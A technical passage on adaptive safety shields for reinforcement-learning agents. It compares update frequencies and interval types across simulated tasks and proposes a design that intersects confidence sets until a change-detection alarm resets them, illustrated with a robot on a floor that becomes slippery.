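In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many safety violations during training as a shield computed from the true probabilities. Its benefit over no shield was greatest in the crossroads and gravity tasks. In the gravity task, 99.2% of episodes under the final unshielded policy were unsafe, compared with 3.9% under the default adaptive shield, but the shield also reduced the average reward from 30.35 to 8.27. A shield based on the true probabilities gave a reward of 19.86 with 4.5% unsafe episodes, so much of the lost reward came from uncertainty about the model.

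A cautious estimate did not always make the final policy safer. In the aircraft task, the agent found an imperfect route early and collected more data along it. The intervals for that route became narrower than those for less explored states, so the route looked safer. The shield later kept the agent on it, even though a better route may have existed.

The type of interval mattered too. Hoeffding intervals need more data to narrow, so they sometimes stayed too wide for actions to meet the threshold. With point estimates, the agent in the antlion task almost never left the area around its starting point.

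### Reward drops and the frequency of updates

Reward dropped temporarily after shield updates in the antlion, sinkholes and gravity tasks. The first update, after 1,000 episodes, had the greatest effect.

The next table gives the results for updates every 250 to 2,000 episodes. Each cell contains the final policy's average reward and its percentage of unsafe episodes. The delay made no difference in the crossroads task, which the table omits.

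| Environment | Every 250 | Every 500 | Every 1,000 | Every 1,500 | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94 / 12.9% | 14.99 / 10.5% | 14.89 / 8.3% | 14.81 / 7.8% | 14.72 / 7.0% |
| Antlion | −10.74 / 9.7% | −10.46 / 11.0% | 5.27 / 4.5% | 6.17 / 3.7% | 6.06 / 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 78.71 / 5.4% | 84.78 / 4.1% | 57.05 / 3.6% | 54.40 / 3.6% | 57.93 / 3.6% |
| Gravity | −2.32 / 0.0% | 2.95 / 1.9% | 8.27 / 3.9% | 11.02 / 3.5% | 12.92 / 8.2% |

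No single delay between updates was best in every task. With frequent updates, rewards were much lower in the antlion and gravity tasks but higher in the sinkholes task. In the aircraft task, the final policy was almost twice as likely to be unsafe with a delay of 250 episodes as with a delay of 2,000.

The delay determines both how often permissions can be revoked and how much data the first informed shield uses, so either could explain the poor antlion results. With a delay of 250, that shield uses a quarter of the default amount of data, and it then influences which data the agent collects next. The experiment does not separate this effect from the effect of the number of updates.

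### Exploration outside the shield

The loop draws its random actions from the full set, including those the shield blocks. This lets the system collect data about a blocked action and permit it later. When Brorholt and colleagues restricted random choices to permitted actions, the agent eventually stopped exploring new actions once the shield had found one acceptable route. In the antlion and gravity tasks, this kept it from finding better routes.

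Such exploration would also reduce the harm from mistaken revocations, since a revoked action would still produce some data. But the data would arrive slowly, because in a state with four actions, the agent tries a given blocked one in about 1.25% of its visits to that state. The 185 attempts that a robot without slips needs for a single Hoeffding check would take about 14,800 visits.

The shield's safety guarantee does not cover these steps. In an episode of 100 steps, the chance of at least one random choice is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%, so even a shield that permitted only safe actions could not prevent all violations during training. But the intervals can remain valid if they come from a confidence sequence.

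### What a comparison would have to measure

Brorholt and colleagues measured rewards, violations, fallback use and the error in the model estimates. They did not count how many permitted actions each update revoked, so their results cannot show what nesting would have changed. Nesting might not have prevented the large drop after the first update, since switching a state from the fallback to the threshold can also revoke actions.

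Hamel-De le Court and colleagues never update their shield during training, so their experiments do not answer the question either. There may be no published experiment that runs the same shield with and without nested sets.

Such an experiment would need confidence sequences in both versions, so that any difference came from the intersection and not from the intervals. It would record the permitted actions at every update and count revocations separately for states that use the threshold and states that use the fallback. It would have to keep the time of the first update fixed while varying the number of later ones. A second series, in which the environment changes, could measure how long each version kept unsafe permissions.

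### A proposal: nest until an alarm

The following proposed design has not yet been tested experimentally. It divides the robot's operation into periods, intersects confidence sets only within each period, and uses a separate alarm to end a period when the environment appears to have changed.

Before the robot starts, the engineers choose a conservative prior set R. It has to contain the transition probabilities of every environment in which they expect the robot to work. For the fast action, R might allow any slip probability from 0 to 0.30. Each period then runs as follows:

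1. The system starts with B_0 = R and a new confidence sequence with error probability δ.
2. At each update, it intersects the latest confidence set with the previous running intersection and recomputes the shield.
3. Alongside this, it runs the detector of Shekhar and Ramdas, which starts another confidence sequence with every attempt. Each of these has a much smaller error probability α, and the detector raises an alarm when their intersection is empty.
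4. After an alarm, or if the shield's own running intersection becomes empty, the system discards the period's data, returns to R and begins a new period.

The detector has no influence on permissions within a period, so the engineers can choose α separately from δ.

For an action with two outcomes, the beta mixture provides suitable sets. With more outcomes, the system can use one mixture per successor and divide δ among the mixtures, which keeps the model an interval MDP. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* constructs confidence sequences for the whole vector of probabilities. These sets could be more precise, but the system would need a more general solver or have to enclose them in intervals.

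The next table shows results for the design on the floor that becomes slippery, with the slip probability again rising from 0.026 to 0.15. All columns use beta mixtures and average slip counts, with δ = 0.05 for the shield and α = 0.0001 for the alarm. The detector's sequences keep their tightest bounds. The last three columns give numbers of attempts after the change.

| Attempts before the change | Latest set alone revokes the action | Running intersection becomes empty | Separate alarm |
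|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 | 550 | 460 |
| 2,000 | 1,610 | 700 | 170 |
| 8,000 | 8,740 | 1,180 | 110 |

The shield based on the latest set reacts fastest when the history is short, but the separate alarm is by far the fastest when it is long. After 8,000 attempts on a dry floor, the robot would slip about 17 times before the alarm went off, compared with about 180 times before the running intersection became empty.

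### What holds in each phase

The guarantees depend on whether the environment has changed and whether the alarm has noticed:

| Phase | Permitted actions | Safety guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities have stayed fixed since the period began | can only grow | with probability at least 1 − δ, every action that passes the threshold test is within the tolerated risk |
| The probabilities have changed, but there has been no alarm | can still only grow | none |
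| The alarm has just returned the system to R | shrink to those that R allows | all actions that pass the test are within the tolerated risk if R contains the new probabilities |
| A new period has begun and the probabilities are fixed again | can only grow from there | the same as in the first phase |

In the table, growth refers only to the threshold test, since permissions under the fallback can still shrink. The first guarantee applies to each period separately and holds however long the period lasts, because a confidence sequence is valid under any stopping rule, including one based on an alarm. With δ = 0.05, up to one in twenty periods may on average have a wrong set. To limit the chance of any error over all periods to δ, the system can give period j an error probability of 6δ/(π²j²), but the shield then takes longer to permit actions in later periods.

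The second phase is dangerous, and the design can shorten it but not eliminate it. The delay is measured in attempts at the changed action, so an action that the robot takes once a day could remain permitted for months after its risk had risen. Scheduled supervised trials would reduce this delay and would also show when a blocked action had become safe, for example after the robot got new tyres.

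A gradual change weakens the guarantee in the last phase. If the floor is still getting wetter when the new period begins, the new data again reflect an average over changing conditions. The operators could wait until conditions settle, or use only the latest sets until then and start intersecting them afterward.

### The cost of false alarms

A false alarm revokes correct permissions. With α = 0.0001, the first false alarm comes after at least 10,000 observations on average. A robot that slips once in twenty attempts then needs about 40 hours of supervised trials to regain the fast action.

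Lowering α to 0.000001 raises the minimum average to a million observations. In the example with 8,000 earlier attempts, the delay before a correct alarm rises only from about 110 to 170 attempts. With 500 earlier attempts, it rises from about 460 to 1,020, so a very low α is a better choice once the system has a long history. The engineers must set any schedule for lowering α before they see the data.

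The engineers also have to decide how much of the model an alarm resets. Resetting only the affected state and action preserves most of the robot's permissions, and it makes sense if the likely cause is local, such as a loose tile. A wet floor or worn tyres would affect many actions, including some that the robot has not tried since the change, so the system should return every action that the same cause could affect to R, even though only one triggered the alarm.
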